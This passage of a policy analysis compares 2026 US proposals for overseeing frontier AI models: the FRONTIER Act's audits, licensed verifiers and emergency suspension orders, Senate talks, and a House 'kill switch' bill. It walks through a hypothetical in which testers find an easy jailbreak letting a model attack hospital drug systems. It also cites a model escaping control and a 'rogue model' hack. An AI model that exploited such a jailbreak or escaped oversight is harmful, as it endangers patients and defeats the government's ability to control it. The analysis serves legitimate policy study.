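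Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits start in 2028. None of the laws lets the state hold back a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a broader text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, dated 2 June, combined transparency duties with outside audits and mandatory referral of matters involving imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, but the rules would expire after three years. The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation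 bill*.

The sponsors introduced the core of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and added the emergency power. The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety report by the time it deploys the model. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a safety framework and an annual audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

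These private verifiers, rather than CAISI, would supply much of the evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favourably, points out that the middle group's auditors check only whether a company follows its framework. A licensed verifier has to judge whether the company's safety practices are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

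ARI objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a seriously dangerous model "in the hands of the developers", who have a strong incentive to find that the benefits outweigh the risk. The verifier partly addresses this objection because it can contradict the company, but it cannot stop a launch. ARI credits the bill for letting the government stop one.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious unsupervised misconduct such as a cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present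 or impending", so the risk has to be near, but the disaster could be months away. The Secretary could plausibly use the power against a model that was about to launch.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
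2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
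5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The developer therefore benefits if the Secretary does nothing, because launches go ahead by default and orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them. While an order is in force, though, the Secretary has a lot of power. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. A model could be off the market for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

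The bill deals well with some forms of evasion, because an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could still train a dangerous model using slightly fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26. This will get easier as training becomes more efficient, and the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Howard Lutnick could still have stopped Fable the same day, but he would have had to describe the risk, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress within three days. He could perhaps have avoided these requirements by citing a different reason, such as foreign access.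 The government could also still make informal requests like the one to OpenAI, because the bill makes improper restrictions unenforceable and a request is unenforceable anyway.

In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. ARI dislikes that the clause has no expiry date. The coalition letter that ARI published in September asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

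### The Senate talks and the "kill switch"

Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their draft, a company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also impose a duty of care on developers, who would have to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

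The senators had published no text and had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof of a developer's precautions. That would put part of the burden on the developer, but the size of that part would depend on what happened if the proof was poor and whether the developer had to provide it before launch.

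Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

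Ted Lieu's House "kill switch" bill deals with models that are already dangerous. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would make that decision.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by 9 September. The bill has three sponsors from each party, which is unusual for AI legislation with penalties this heavy. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

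### A flaw found on day 20

Suppose the US government gets a model on day 0 for a 30-day test. The developer plans to give it to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 60. On day 20 the testers find a jailbreak that a beginner could learn in an hour. With it, the model can break into a system that many hospitals use to dispense drugs, and an attack could seriously injure hundreds of patients. A filter would block only the testers' exact method. Retraining the model would remove the ability but take until day 70, and the developer refuses to wait.

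Under Executive Order 14409, the testers can explain the danger and ask for a delay. The developer does not have to reply, and both launches go ahead on schedule. Officials could warn hospitals or look for another law, as they did in June.

Now suppose a law required a 30-day wait, let the agency pause it while the developer answered questions in writing, and let the agency go to court. The testers send questions on day 20, pausing the wait with ten days left. The developer answers on day 26 that it will add the filter and nothing more. The wait resumes and ends on day 36, so the partners get the model six days late and the public launch does not move. To stop that launch, the agency has to persuade a judge before day 60, though it would have the developer's signed refusal as evidence.

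In Europe, the Commission might not know about the finding, because the tests are American. Even if it did, its authority to act would be clear only after the launch on day 60. It could then demand access, confirm the flaw and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but an evaluation and a formal decision would probably take weeks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary gives the developer a week to fix the flaw and serves a provisional order on day 28. The order lasts until day 73. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 38, the last possible day, the Secretary has until day 68 to rule, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order issued on day 70 would last until day 160. The Secretary could restrict only the public launch and let the partners begin on day 30, so that the makers of the hospital system could start work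 on a patch.

| Rules | Who has to act after day 20 | Public launch if the developer refuses to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Day 60 |
| 30-day wait, stoppable clock and court | The developer has to answer, then the agency has to sue | Day 60, unless a judge stops it |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, after the launch | Day 60, with a possible withdrawal later |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Day 73, or day 160 with a final order |

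The bottom row would change if the flaw could help criminals steal $200 million from small banks but injure nobody. The harm would fall below both of the FRONTIER Act's limits, so the Secretary could not issue an order. The agency in the second row could still sue if Congress had given judges a broader standard.

The rules would differ most if the developer planned to publish the weights on day 60. A European recall would then come after people had copied the weights, and the American court could act only before the launch.
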